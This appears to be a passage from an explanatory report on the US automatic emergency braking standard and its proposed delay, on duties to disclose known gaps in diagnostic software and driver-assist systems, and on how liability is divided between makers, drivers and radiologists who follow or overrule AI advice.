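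Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127 sets detailed requirements for automatic emergency braking. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, and must brake for an imminent collision with one at up to 90 mph. It must also brake for pedestrians at up to 45 mph and detect them in daylight and darkness. A car travelling at the speeds of the two Fords, 72 and 75 mph, would therefore have to brake but would not have to avoid the collision.

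The standard also covers some of what the car tells its driver. Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) confirms that cars need a forward collision warning and clarifies the requirements for its sound and visual signals. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* reports that the system must also inform the driver when it malfunctions or when its performance is adjusted so that it can no longer meet the standard.

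Most carmakers have to comply by 1 September 2029, but this date will probably change. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (November 2026), NHTSA announced a plan to move it to 1 September 2031, and from 2030 to 2032 for small manufacturers. The extension is still a proposal, despite the headline, and the public has 60 days to comment after its official publication.

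NHTSA's reason is that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. The carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, has sued to block the standard. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, the association considers avoiding collisions at 62 mph unrealistic and expects the standard to make cars behave erratically and confuse drivers. In its proposal, NHTSA asks for evidence on needless braking.

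*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group finds the decision odd because the government is also trying to speed up the introduction of autonomous vehicles, which need automatic braking too.

The test results support the carmakers' claim that the standard is difficult to meet. They are also a good reason to tell today's drivers that emergency braking is less reliable at high speed and in the dark. NHTSA's announcement does not propose such a warning, although warning drivers would take far less time than improving the brakes.

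### Disclosing a known gap

Suppose a maker knows that its chest software rarely marks nodules behind the heart, or that its car won't slow for a stationary vehicle above a certain speed. Whether it has to tell the user depends on the product and the country:

| Rules | Product | Must the maker disclose the gap? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US device regulation | Software that marks suspicious areas in scans | Yes, in the labelling |
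| US exemption for decision support | Software that advises from medical information | Not strictly, but FDA recommends it as a way to qualify |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Most diagnostic software | Yes, in the instructions |
| UN Regulation No. 171 | Partial automation in Europe | Yes, in the information for drivers |
| US vehicle safety standards | Partial automation | No specific duty |

The braking standard wouldn't close this gap in the American rules because it covers only emergency braking. A carmaker could meet it and still sell adaptive cruise control that does not respond to stationary vehicles at motorway speed. The emergency system would then have to brake for the stopped vehicle at the last moment, and the driver might never learn that cruise control had not responded to it.

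A statement of purpose makes a system's limits clearer to radiologists than to drivers. A radiologist who reads in the labelling that a program detects lung nodules can infer that it doesn't look for broken ribs. But a driver who reads that cruise control keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead would reasonably expect it to slow for a stopped one, so the driver needs to be told if it won't.

Even a strict duty to disclose covers only weaknesses that the maker knows about or should have foreseen. The Google team in Cai's study, for example, did not at first know how its software performed on crushed tissue. If the law required makers to disclose only what they knew, they would have an incentive not to look for weaknesses. The AI Act partly avoids this by also covering foreseeable circumstances, but a regulator may find it hard to prove that a company should have foreseen a particular weakness.

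### Who is responsible when supervision fails

Makers of partial automation argue that they told the driver to supervise. CLEPA, the European association of car-parts makers, describes the driver as "fully responsible" for monitoring the road and the system. This position has some merit, because no carmaker can prevent every kind of misuse. The driver in Philadelphia, for example, was drunk and far above the speed limit. If makers had to pay for every crash that happened while a feature was on, they might also withdraw features that prevent more crashes than they cause.

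Critics reply that people are poor at watching a machine that almost never fails, and that makers know this when they design it. A warning in the manual doesn't make a person any better at staying alert for three hours. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human in such a system a "moral crumple zone", because he takes the blame for a failure he had little control over.

The law gives critics some support. American product liability law treats a defective design and an inadequate warning as separate faults, and courts commonly hold that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products sold from December 2026. Its preamble similarly states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

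Juries can also divide the blame between driver and maker. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found a Tesla driver two thirds responsible for a fatal 2019 crash and Tesla one third. The driver had Autopilot on and was overriding its speed control with the accelerator while reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla's share came to about $243 million, including punitive damages, and the company said it would appeal. One verdict doesn't settle the law, but it shows that telling drivers to supervise the system may not fully protect its maker.

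Dividing responsibility seems right, and makers can do it more fairly than by citing the manual. A car with a driver-facing camera can record how often drivers look away. If a maker learns that many sober drivers who appear attentive miss hazards in the same way, it has evidence of a design problem and should be expected to fix it.

Clinicians face a different pressure, because following the machine can look legally safer than departing from it. Suppose a radiologist thinks that a marked spot has a probability *p* of being cancer. Let *H* be the harm of missing a cancer, *R* the harm of an unnecessary recall, and *L* the extra cost to her of a lawsuit if she misses a cancer that the software marked. If she considers only the patient, she should recall the woman when

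*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *R*

If she also fears a lawsuit, she will do so when

*p* × (*H* + *L*) > (1 − *p*) × *R*

Suppose *H* is 49 and *R* is 1, which are invented values. She should then recall the woman if *p* is above 2%. If *L* is 50, the threshold falls to 1%, so she recalls some women who would be better off without further tests. When the software marks nothing, she may instead feel pressure not to recall, because she could defend herself by pointing out that the software missed the cancer too.

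Experiments with mock jurors suggest this fear is reasonable. In 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer found that jurors judged physicians more favourably if they accepted an AI's advice to provide standard care than if they rejected it. Physicians gained no similar advantage by rejecting advice to do something unusual. In a 2025 study by Bernstein and colleagues, jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if the AI had found it than if the AI had also missed it. Real juries hear much more evidence than these participants did, including expert testimony.

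Drivers have no comparable reason to defer to the car, since a driver who lets it hit something has failed in his legal duty. Better disclosure might reduce the pressure on radiologists to defer to the AI. In the study by Bernstein's group, jurors who knew how often the AI raised false alarms were more lenient towards a radiologist who had overruled it. A hospital that records this rate for its own software could help its radiologists defend a sensible decision to ignore a mark.
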